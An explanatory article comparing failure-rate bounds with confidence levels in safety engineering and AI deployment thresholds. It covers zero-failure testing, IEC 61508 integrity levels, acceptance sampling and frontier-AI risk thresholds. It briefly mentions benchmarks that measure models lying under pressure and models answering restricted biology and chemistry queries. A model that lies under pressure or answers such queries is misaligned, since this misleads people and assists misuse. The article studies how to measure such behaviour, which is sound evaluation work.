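# Reliability targets and confidence targets in AI deployment thresholds

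## What each kind of target requires

A reliability target limits how often a system may fail. For example, the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor might have to fail fewer than 1 in 1,000 times when it is needed. A confidence target requires enough evidence for an assessor to conclude, at a stated level of confidence such as 95% or 99%, that the system meets that limit. Safety engineers have used both for decades, and AI developers and regulators now write similar limits into the rules that decide whether a model is deployed. The two targets are separate requirements, and some rules contain only one of them, but they are easy to confuse because a statement like "we are 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand uses" contains both.

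### One test record, several readings

Suppose an assessor puts a system through 2,995 independent trials, drawn from the same mix of situations it will meet in use, and sees no failures. How reliable is the system?

These targets concern a system's failure rate, which is how often it fails per use, per hour or per mile. For equipment that acts only when called on, engineers use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) uses the example of a reactor's protection software, where a demand is a set of sensor readings that requires the software to shut the reactor down and keep it safe.

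The obvious answer is a point estimate, the single value that fits the data best. Zero failures in 2,995 trials gives a point estimate of zero. Nobody should take that at face value, since a system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 would produce the same clean record about three times in four. It is more useful to start from a bound, meaning the highest failure rate that a rule allows, and to ask how surprising the clean record would be if the system's pfd sat exactly at that bound. Call the bound $p$, the number of trials $n$ and the confidence level $C$. The chance of no failures at all is

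$$(1-p)^n.$$

The record supports "pfd below $p$" at confidence $C$ if that chance is small enough:

$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For a bound of 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, which rounds up to the 2,995 trials. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) runs the same derivation in reverse, fixing the number of failure-free trials and solving for the highest failure rate that the record still allows. The same 2,995 trials give quite different maximum failure rates at different confidence levels.

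| Confidence level | The clean record supports a pfd below |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 4,300 |
| 90% | about 1 in 1,300 |
| 95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | about 1 in 650 |

The system and the test are the same in every row. A vendor who wants a flattering number can report the top row, a cautious regulator can insist on the bottom one, and both will have done the arithmetic correctly. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations*, a software vendor's technical documentation, says that engineers often use the top row's 50% figure as a point estimate when a test has produced no failures, but it urges great care in interpreting that figure. A system with a pfd of 1 in 4,300 has about a 50% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure.

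In the reactor case, the utility wanted to demonstrate a pfd of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. By the formula, this takes 4,603 failure-free demands, and the parties settled on 5,000. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise AI systems, gives the counts at 95% confidence as 29 failure-free trials for a bound of 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100, and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% at the 1 in 1,000 bound therefore takes about 1,600 more trials. Tightening the bound increases the count far more, since a bound ten times tighter takes about ten times as many trials.

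All of these counts are valid only if the trials are independent. In the financial-document setting, they are not independent if the tester counts several pages from one bank statement as separate trials, because an error on one page makes errors on the others more likely.

### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability of safety

In classical statistics, a confidence level is how often a procedure, over many repetitions, yields a limit that really holds. The 95% row therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this system's pfd is below 1 in 1,000, since a particular system either meets the bound or doesn't. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the confidence level applies to a long sequence of intervals and not to any single one. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* likewise distinguishes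 a confidence procedure, which is random, from the interval it produces, which is fixed once the data are in.

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 systems with the 2,995-trial rule. Ninety of them have a pfd just above 1 in 1,000, and ten never fail. Each of the ninety has a 5% chance of completing the trials without a failure, so on average four or five of them pass, along with all ten good ones. The probability that a passing system is good enough is therefore about 69%, even though the test meets its stated confidence level. If ninety systems were perfect and ten were bad, that probability would be above 99% with the same test, because more of the systems tested would be good.

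To get from the test record to a probability about one system, an assessor needs what Bayesian statisticians call a prior, a view of what was plausible before the test. Updating the prior on the evidence gives a credence, which is the assessor's probability that a claim is true given everything known. Littlewood and Wright did this for the reactor software with a uniform prior, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. They found that 99% credence required 4,602 demands without a failure, one fewer than the classical answer.

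That near-agreement probably encourages people to treat the two ideas as interchangeable, but it depends on the prior. A uniform prior assigns a 99.9% probability to the software failing more often than 1 in 1,000, which is a strange thing to believe about reactor protection software, and an assessor with a different prior will reach a different conclusion. Even people who study this confusion often make it themselves. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, criticises a 1999 study for presenting something close to the probability reading as the correct interpretation.

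Credence also includes doubts that the formula leaves out. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) separate uncertainty about how the system will behave from uncertainty about the assessment itself, where the data may be incomplete or the model behind the calculation may be wrong. A 95% confidence level assumes that the statistical model is correct, while a 95% credence is supposed to include the chance that it's mistaken.

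Some safety claims can only be given a credence, because there is no series of identical trials from which to calculate a long-run frequency. One example is the claim that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk." *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines this claim and treats confidence as the probability, from 0 to 1, that the argument adequately supports it.

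On the classical reading, the 95% or 99% confidence applies to a test procedure that the parties fix beforehand and then follow. If a developer can instead resubmit the same system as often as it likes, the system will eventually pass, whatever its true pfd. Littlewood and Wright raise this problem for a regulator who responds to each failure by setting the same 4,603-demand test again.

### What goes missing when a rule has only one target

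In December 2025 xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, published a framework that set two upper bounds as conditions for deployment, without giving a sample size or confidence level for either. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, and be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure to lie.

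A model that answers 1 restricted query out of 25 has an observed rate of 4%, as does one that answers 400 out of 10,000. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 18% in the first case but only about 4.3% in the second. Both models would satisfy the rule as written, if "rate" means the observed rate. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong forum critique of an earlier xAI document with the same two limits, complained that xAI had not disclosed whether it met the 1-in-20 limit, and that meeting the limits would be little evidence of safety anyway. Adding a confidence level would not have fixed the second complaint, which is about the choice of benchmark and bound.

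China's national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), requires at least 90% of a model's outputs to be free of the listed risks, on a sample of at least 1,000 test questions. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, on a sample of at least 300. The test method includes no confidence level, but the sample size and pass mark together imply one. A model whose true rate of unacceptable outputs is 11%, above the 10% limit, would pass a single 1,000-question check about one time in six. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit, the pass mark would have to be about 84 unacceptable outputs instead of 100. It is hard to tell from the standard whether its drafters wanted that extra strictness.

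The same gap exists outside AI. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets bands of allowed failure probability. Bloomfield and colleagues found that its 1998 edition did not explicitly address how confident an assessor must be that a system belongs in its band. The part on hardware specified 70% confidence for certain failure data, but the part on software did not mention confidence.

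A confidence level with no bound on the failure rate is worse, because any test record supports some claim at 95% confidence. After one trial without a failure, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than 95% of the time. After ten such trials, the bound falls to 26%. The statement "We tested to 95% confidence" is therefore meaningless unless it includes the bound.

Recent proposals for testing AI systems mostly specify both a failure threshold and a confidence level. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes acceptance tests for control software that a buyer can run but cannot inspect. The buyer certifies the software only if the upper confidence limit on its failure probability is at or below a preset threshold. In its rule, the confidence level accounts for the uncertainty of a finite test, and the threshold expresses how much risk the buyer will tolerate.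 Srivastava uses the same rule and adds that the assessor must choose the threshold before testing. If the upper limit exceeds the threshold, the claim counts as unresolved, meaning the system has not passed but has not been proven dangerous.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems (2026)* applies the idea to failures of a kind testers have not yet seen. As results come in, its method recalculates an upper limit on the chance of encountering such a failure, and testers stop when that limit drops below the threshold. The calculation accounts for checking the results repeatedly, so testers don't have to fix the number of trials in advance.

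### What an AI deployment rule can limit

The limits discussed so far apply to failure rates. Rules for AI systems may instead limit the probability of harm in the world or a model's capabilities.

Limits on the rate of a harmful behaviour are the targets most similar to the pfd. xAI's 1-in-20 limit was one, and the 90% rule in the Chinese standard is another. An assessor can check whether a system meets such a limit by sampling queries, counting bad answers and applying the binomial arithmetic above.

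The probability of harm is harder to test directly than the probability of failure. Srivastava points out that failure and harm are different events, because a control may catch a failure before it reaches anyone, and a system that works as intended can still do damage. For harm that starts with a failure, Srivastava multiplies the chance of the failure, the chance that it leads to harm despite the controls, and the average severity of that harm. As an invented example, a system that fails once in 1,000 uses, behind controls that stop 99 failures in 100, causes harm once in 100,000 uses, or ten times a day at a million uses a day. The failure rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the amount of harm. Misuse complicates the estimate further because users can retry. If each attempt at a restricted query succeeded independently 1 time in 20, a user who tried 14 times would have better than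 even odds of getting an answer.

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, the California law that xAI's 2025 framework cites defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, says that risk thresholds are most directly linked to what society cares about, but that they are hard to use at present because frontier AI lacks the historical data and well-understood failure modes that aviation regulators can draw on.

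Developers have therefore mostly used capability thresholds, which name a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) defined "capability threshold" for their 166 respondents as covering both capabilities and adequate mitigations, but noted that others use the term for capabilities alone.

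A capability threshold is a level to stay below. It concerns whether a model can give dangerous help, while a failure rate measures how often it does. If testers use a poor method of drawing the ability out, 2,995 unsuccessful attempts may show only that the method was poor. "Reliability" therefore applies to capabilities only by analogy, and the zero-failure formula doesn't carry over. Capability thresholds still need some standard of confidence, however. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainties, but the Forum's brief lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold among the open questions.

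All three quantities can appear in one document. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) sorts model behaviours into abuse potential, worrying propensities and dual-use capabilities, and commits to estimating the probability and severity of harm. The framework no longer includes the 1-in-20 and 1-in-2 limits, and the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold now rests on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

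There are four main views on how to combine a bound with a standard of evidence. Functional safety engineers set a maximum failure rate based on the harm a failure would cause, usually in bands called safety integrity levels. Practitioners of acceptance sampling require a stated confidence, using a plan that fixes the number of trials and the failures allowed before anyone sees a result. Bayesian assessors prefer to combine both targets into one probability, the expected pfd, which is the average of the possible pfd values weighted by the assessor's credence in each. Under a precautionary view, which matters most for capability thresholds, the developer applies the stronger safeguards unless the evidence rules the danger out.

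## The case for setting a maximum failure rate

People who live near a chemical plant care how often its protective systems fail. Running 3,000 tests instead of 300 makes no difference to them unless it changes what the operator installs. On this view, a safety target should state the maximum rate of harm that society will tolerate, and confidence should be handled separately, when assessors measure whether a system meets that rate.

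Schenkelberg (2016), in *The Relationship Between Reliability Goals and Statistical Confidence*, distinguishes reliability from confidence for ordinary products, after seeing people confuse the two when they set goals. A reliability goal balances what customers expect, what is technically possible and what the business wants. Schenkelberg's example is a phone that has a 99% chance of making and receiving calls in Northern California over two years. The 99% is a reliability, although it looks like a confidence level. It describes the phone, and its meaning doesn't depend on whether anyone tests one.

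The case for a maximum failure rate looks strongest at the design stage. An engineer choosing between one sensor and two has no test record yet, so a confidence level has nothing to apply to, but the engineer still needs to know whether the function may fail once in 100 demands or once in 10,000. Whether a system meets a rate target also doesn't depend on how much it has been tested. If the target were "95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000", a system with 2,500 failure-free trials would miss it and the same system with 2,995 would meet it, even though the system had not changed.

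Supporters of a maximum failure rate can still require strong evidence before anyone deploys a system. They only want to set the tolerable rate separately from the standard of proof, so that the public or its regulators decide how much harm to accept and specialists decide how much data to collect. The two decisions aren't fully separate, because a lax standard of proof lets through more systems that exceed the limit and so also affects how many people get hurt.

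### From tolerable risk to an integrity level

Several industries already set numerical limits on risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives some examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means adding protection until the cost of adding more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

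IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), turns a tolerable risk into a requirement on a particular piece of equipment. Engineers first estimate how often the accident would happen without the protective function they are designing, then divide that by the tolerable frequency. The result is the risk reduction that the function has to supply, and it determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL). Each extra factor of ten adds one level. If SIL 4 would not reduce the risk enough, the engineers have to add another kind of protection, such as a pressure relief valve. Part 5 of the standard (IEC, 2010) illustrates quantitative and qualitative methods for choosing the level.

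| Level | Demand mode: average pfd | Continuous mode: hourly rate of dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 | between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 | between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million |

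In demand mode, SIL $n$ means an average pfd between $10^{-(n+1)}$ and $10^{-n}$. This column is for functions that the plant needs once a year or less, such as an emergency shutdown. The hourly column is for functions that act more often or all the time. The limits in the two columns look very different but are consistent. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) calculates that a SIL 4 function with one demand a year may fail no more than once in 10,000 years. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so that is about one failure in $10^8$ hours, which is also the SIL 4 limit in continuous mode.

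Here is an invented example. A chemical reactor loses its cooling about once every five years. If nothing intervenes, the vessel bursts. A relief valve prevents this in 99 cases out of 100, and a worker is close enough to be killed a quarter of the time. Without any further protection, the frequency of a fatal accident is

$$0.2 \times 0.01 \times 0.25 = 5 \times 10^{-4} \text{ per year},$$

or one death in 2,000 years. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) puts the UK's maximum tolerable risk for workers in large industrial plants at 1 in 1,000 per year and the target at 1 in a million. The reactor is already inside the maximum but far from the target. To reach the target, the plant adds an automatic shutdown, whose pfd must be no higher than

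$$\frac{10^{-6}}{5 \times 10^{-4}} = 0.002,$$

or 1 in 500. That falls in the SIL 2 band. However, a shutdown system that fails almost once in 100 demands is also SIL 2, and with it workers would die nearly five times as often as the target allows. The specification therefore has to include the 1 in 500 figure, or else require SIL 3.

### What engineers can do with a rate

Engineers can trade one safeguard against another in this example because they can multiply rates along a chain of protections. If the plant installed a valve that fails once in 1,000 demands instead of once in 100, the shutdown system would need a pfd of only 1 in 50, and a cheaper SIL 1 design would be enough. Confidence levels can't be used this way, because engineers can't work out how often the vessel bursts from knowing that the assessors are 95% confident in the valve and 95% confident in the shutdown system.

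Multiplying failure rates is only valid if the protections fail independently, or if the engineer uses the failure rate of each one given that the earlier ones have failed. Suppose a blocked pipe disables both the relief valve and the shutdown system in 1 demand out of 1,000. Multiplying their separate failure rates gives one joint failure in 50,000 demands. The blocked pipe alone makes joint failures 50 times more frequent, so the plant misses its target by the same factor. A draft of the next edition of Part 2, which IEC (2025) circulated for a vote, adds requirements on such common causes of failure.

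Rates also make it possible to compare designs and industries. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) compares the levels of several standards by their approximate hourly failure rates and places the strictest automotive level next to SIL 4, at about one failure in $10^8$ hours. Within a single design, a rate serves as a budget that can be divided among components. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* gives a target of one failure in $10^7$ flight hours for a whole aircraft and one in $10^9$ for each key component, which allows for about a hundred such components.

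The same arithmetic shows that a classifier with 99% accuracy can seem nearly good enough and still fall far short of a safety requirement. The best classifiers on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, make about one error in 100 images, even when they get five guesses per image. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* points out that if a car can tolerate one failure in a billion images, a classifier that fails once in 100 million is still ten times too unreliable.

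### Where IEC 61508 mentions confidence

The first edition of IEC 61508 gave scattered confidence figures but no clear rule in its requirements on evidence, where one would expect a rule if confidence belongs to measurement. Besides the 70% for hardware failure data, Bloomfield and colleagues found 70% again for operating history, a table that rated 95% confidence as low effectiveness and 99.9% as high, and examples of 95% and 99% for operating experience.

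For a component that has run without failure, the 95% upper limit on its hourly failure rate is about 2.5 times the 70% limit, and the 99% limit is about 3.8 times the 70% limit. Each SIL band spans a factor of ten, so a supporter of rate targets could fairly say that choosing the right band matters more than choosing the right confidence level. But these ratios only account for sampling error. Safety assessors may also doubt the data or the model, which is why they sometimes credit a system with one SIL lower than the evidence indicates.

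The second edition, which IEC (2010) describes as a technical revision of the first, is still in force and gave confidence in the data a new role in hardware design. Under the older method, the level a designer can claim depends partly on what share of a component's failures leave the equipment in a safe state. According to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, a handbook summary, the new Route 2H waives this condition if the design has minimum redundancy and users have supplied adequate failure-rate data. PR electronics, an instrument maker, explains that Route 2H assumes a high confidence level in the field data and in return permits less redundancy. Good evidence can therefore allow a simpler design, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that confidence has no place in setting requirements.

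The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. IEC (2026) closed the vote on Part 7 of that edition on 13 November 2026 but still lists the document as in development. The new Part 7 revises the annex on equipment that is "proven in use", where the first edition gave its 95% and 99% examples.

Bloomfield and colleagues would go further than any of these clauses. They revive a proposal from a study of computers in the UK nuclear industry to supplement ALARP with a principle that assessors must be as confident as reasonably practicable. Regulators had not adopted this principle by 2007. It would keep the maximum failure rate and add a duty to keep looking for evidence, but like ALARP, it has no defined stopping point.

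### Integrity levels without a measured rate

A more serious objection is that failure rates are harder to measure for software than for hardware. Hardware wears out and breaks at random, so a manufacturer can calculate a failure rate by counting failures across thousands of identical valves. Software fails when it receives inputs that its designers handled wrongly, and it fails every time those exact circumstances recur. IEC 61508 deals with such systematic faults mainly by prescribing development methods, which are more demanding at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). In practice, suppliers often claim SIL 3 for software because they followed the SIL 3 process, although nobody has measured how often the software fails.

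This undermines the scheme, because the SIL was originally a number to be multiplied. If the reactor's shutdown software has the right paperwork but an unknown pfd, the plant can't calculate how often the vessel will burst. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* says that when a SIL is the target, it must also be the criterion for judging success, and that there may be no way to prove the claim without a failure rate that engineers can derive with confidence.

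A program has a probability of failing on the next demand, because nobody knows in advance which inputs will trigger a fault or when they will turn up. Some software experts used to argue that failure rates are meaningless for software because its faults are systematic. Bloomfield and colleagues found the first edition inconsistent on this point. Its Part 1 rejected quantified reliability for software, while Parts 3 and 7 discussed statistical testing of software, and the definition of a SIL implies a rate in any case. They suggest lowering the claimed SIL by at least two levels if only a qualitative argument about process supports it. A two-level cut would take SIL 3 software to SIL 1, which means a pfd a hundred times higher.

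The 2025 draft of Part 2 distinguishes more sharply between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that a design has achieved. This should stop some people from reading a process certificate as a failure rate, but the draft doesn't supply the rate that the certificate lacks.

This shows that engineers sometimes adopt a maximum failure rate as a target and then check something else, not that the target is wrong. The temptation to check something else is stronger with AI, because a machine-learning system's faults are also systematic and the field has much less experience of which development practices lead to which failure rates. A scope note in the draft standard posted by BSI, the British standards body, refers readers to separate ISO/IEC documents for AI.

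### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) concludes that safety practices for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are often out of line with established risk management. For example, few AI developers start from a tolerable level of harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) surveyed companies' limits for cyberattacks and found that most describe what a model can do. It calls for quantitative thresholds, even under uncertainty, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one.

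Koessler and colleagues describe how such a limit could take the form of a risk threshold, requiring, for example, that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and make most decisions with the capability thresholds. Setting capability thresholds this way closely resembles SIL allocation. The company builds a risk model of how an AI's abilities could lead to harm, and looks for the level of ability at which risk would exceed the risk threshold without added safeguards.

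Proponents give three reasons for setting a maximum failure rate. Without one, a company may set capability thresholds that permit far more risk in one area than in another, whereas a limit on expected deaths or dollars of damage applies equally well to cyberattacks and biological weapons. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing the risk estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. Finally, companies tend to ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm without asking how likely that harm is, which can make their thresholds too strict.

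Koessler and colleagues consider present estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and they worry that a fixed limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore think risk thresholds should "inform, but not determine" decisions until the estimates improve. A tolerable accident frequency has a much stronger role in a chemical plant, where engineers divide it by the demand rate to get the required probability of failure on demand. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to define the limits, which fits the idea that the target should express what society will accept.

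### An expected-harm calculation for cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, attempted the calculation that Koessler and colleagues had called for. They wanted common minimum thresholds for all frontier developers and used expected harm as the shared unit for misuse. For each type of attack, expected yearly harm is

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h,$$

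where $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds and $h$ is the average harm from a success. Adding up the extra harm that AI causes across all types of attack gives a total to compare with a limit.

For cyberattacks, they started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divided it among ten types of attack. They then estimated how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, would add to that cost if anyone could use it through a public interface. For password phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20% more with it, or 16 million extra attempts. If 12% of those succeed and each success costs $10,000, the extra harm is $19.2 billion a year. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion a year. As a reference, they used the $1 billion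 in damage from California's definition of catastrophic risk.

The total depends heavily on who can use the model.

| Who can use the model | Estimated extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public interface | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through an interface with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | under $0.01 billion |

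To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. Anterola and colleagues present this as a goal for auditors to check and don't claim that any existing safeguards achieve it.

They say that all the parameter values are their own priors, chosen to illustrate the method, and that nobody should use them for release decisions without independent validation. They picked the ten baseline rows to add up to $500 billion, a total with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They left out any benefit from defenders using AI. For attacks on large companies, they set $P$ at 0.60 because the model had completed a simulated 32-step network attack in 6 runs out of 10. Their own stage-by-stage estimate of the same probability is 0.084, about seven times lower, and they do not resolve the difference.

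Anterola and colleagues firmly defend only one conclusion, that public access exceeds the $1 billion reference value, since even the low end of the baseline gives $13.6 billion. This is probably true on their assumptions, but it is less informative than it looks because most of the total comes from phishing, fraud and common malware. By their figures, a model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add about $49.9 billion, with the other assumptions unchanged. Any model that increased phishing attempts by a little over 1% would pass $1 billion through phishing alone. The problem seems to be the reference value. California's figure applies to a single incident, as they acknowledge, while theirs is a worldwide yearly sum, and $1 billion is only 0.2% of what cybercrime already costs. Nearly every useful model would exceed this limit, so it can't help a company find the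 level of ability at which risk becomes intolerable.

### Where the data run out

Anterola and colleagues did not calculate a total for biological weapons. They use the same formula, with casualties in place of dollars, and break $P$ into stages such as planning an attack, acquiring materials and delivering the weapon. AI mostly helps with information, so a large improvement in planning may change little if acquiring the materials stays hard. But there are almost no sophisticated modern attacks from which to estimate any of the terms. A bad estimate of $P$ could therefore go uncorrected indefinitely, whereas in cybercrime it will eventually conflict with breach reports.

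Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to support any numerical limit for biology. In Anthropic's trials, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory protocols as those without it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below Anthropic's warning level of 2.0, and Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and the ratios came without confidence intervals, so the rise and the dip might both be noise. For AI that automates AI research, they abandoned expected harm as the measure and proposed a limit on the speed of progress, set at five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

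Even for cyberattacks, the trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completes the simulated network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget and a number of runs fixed in advance. They require the lower confidence limit on the completion rate to be above zero so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. But with the method they specify, that limit is above zero whenever at least one run succeeds, so the requirement has no effect. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would set off the trigger in about 40% of ten-run tests and 92% of fifty-run tests. The confidence limit would matter if the trigger were a positive rate, such as 5%. They considered that option but preferred zero, because anyone who sets a specific rate has to defend it.

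## The case for requiring stated confidence

A regulator can't observe a system's failure rate directly and has to infer it from test results. Suppose a rule allows fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 uses, and a developer submits 400 trials without a failure. If the rule sets no standard of evidence, someone has to decide after seeing the results whether 400 trials are enough, and that person may be under pressure to approve the system. On this view, an enforceable rule must set the standard of evidence in advance by stating a confidence level as well as a bound on the failure rate.

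A system can miss the target after 2,500 trials without a failure and meet it after 2,995, even though the system hasn't changed. Supporters accept this because the rule determines when a system may be deployed. Similarly, people must pass a driving test before they may use the road, even if they already drive as well as someone who has passed.

The number of tests run on a chemical plant's shutdown system matters to the people living nearby. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 demands, a system that fails once in 500 still has about a 55% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of getting through 3,000. The longer test doesn't improve any particular system, but it keeps the plant from installing most systems that fail more often than the limit allows.

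### Acceptance sampling and its two risks

In the 1920s, the statisticians Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out the standard method for deciding whether to accept a large lot of parts. A buyer often can't test every part, because testing is expensive or, as with bullets, destroys the part. The buyer instead tests a random sample, counts the defects, and uses the count to accept or reject the whole lot.

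The US military built their ideas into the standard MIL-STD-105, which it cancelled in 1995. Vandenbemden (2026) traces two civilian standards to it, the American Z1.4 and the international ISO 2859-1. The latest edition of the international standard is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026).

In the simplest acceptance sampling plan, the buyer tests $n$ items from a lot and rejects the lot if more than $c$ are defective. To choose $n$ and $c$, the buyer and seller need to agree on two defect rates. The acceptable quality level (AQL) is a rate low enough that the seller wants such lots to be accepted nearly always. The rejectable quality level (RQL) is a rate high enough that the buyer wants such lots to be rejected nearly always. The producer's risk is the chance that a lot exactly at the AQL is rejected, and the consumer's risk is the chance that a lot exactly at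 the RQL is accepted. NIST's handbook page *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives typical values between 1% and 20% for both risks.

Setting a consumer's risk is equivalent to setting a confidence target. If a system passes a plan with a 10% consumer's risk at an RQL of 1%, the test has demonstrated a failure rate below 1% at 90% confidence. However, a confidence target alone doesn't limit the producer's risk, which is the chance that the test rejects a good system.

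For a plan with $n$ trials and up to $c$ failures allowed, the chance that a system with true failure rate $p$ passes is

$$P_{\text{pass}}(p) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The operating characteristic curve plots the probability of passing the test against $p$. For a perfect test, the curve would stay at 100% up to the bound and then drop to zero. Real curves fall more gradually, but they get steeper as the number of trials grows. The US federal regulation *7 CFR Part 43* includes the curve among its legal definitions, so inspectors and sellers can both work out how likely a plan is to accept goods of a given quality.

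### A worked plan

Suppose a buyer wants at least a 90% chance of rejecting a system that fails in 1% of its uses. If the plan allows no failures, the zero-failure formula gives 230 trials. That system then has a 9.9% chance of passing.

Now consider a system that fails in only 0.1% of uses, ten times less often. Its chance of completing the test without a failure is

$$0.999^{230} = 0.794,$$

so the buyer turns it away in about 21% of cases. One unlucky failure is enough.

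The buyer can avoid most of these mistakes by running a longer test and tolerating a few failures. With up to two failures allowed, the smallest number of trials that keeps the consumer's risk at 10% is 531 (a common approximation gives 532). The chances that the 0.1% system has zero, one or two failures are now

$$0.588 + 0.312 + 0.083 = 0.983,$$

and the buyer wrongly rejects it only 1.7% of the time. Allowing one failure in 388 trials is a compromise, with a producer's risk of about 6%.

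| True failure rate | Chance of passing: 230 trials, no failures | Chance of passing: 531 trials, up to 2 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79.4% | 98.3% |
| 0.2% | 63.1% | 90.8% |
| 0.5% | 31.6% | 50.4% |
| 1% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The two plans protect the buyer almost equally against a system with a 1% failure rate, and the extra 301 trials mostly benefit developers whose systems are good. A system needs a failure rate of about 1 in 4,500 to have a 95% chance of passing the shorter test, while 1 in 650 is enough for the longer one. A rule requiring only "90% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%" permits either plan. If a regulator writes the shorter test into the rule, many developers with good systems will fail and ask to retest.

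Borrowing a plan from manufacturing can go wrong in the other direction, because manufacturers often choose plans by the AQL. For example, a plan that tests 80 items and allows two defects accepts lots with a 1% defect rate 95% of the time, which suits a producer whose AQL is 1%. But it also accepts lots with a 5% defect rate 23% of the time. ISO also indexes its plans by the AQL, and protects the buyer partly through rules that switch inspectors to stricter sampling if quality gets worse. Its plans are meant for a continuing series of lots from one production process. A new AI model is more like a single lot, with no later lots in which to catch a mistake, so a regulator should probably start from the RQL and the consumer's risk.

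### Passing on the observed rate

Many release rules skip this planning and compare the observed rate directly with the bound. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes such a gate for applications built on language models. Each time developers merge new code, the software runs a bank of test questions. Among other criteria, at least 95% of interactions must pass the safety checks and at least 80% of tasks must succeed.

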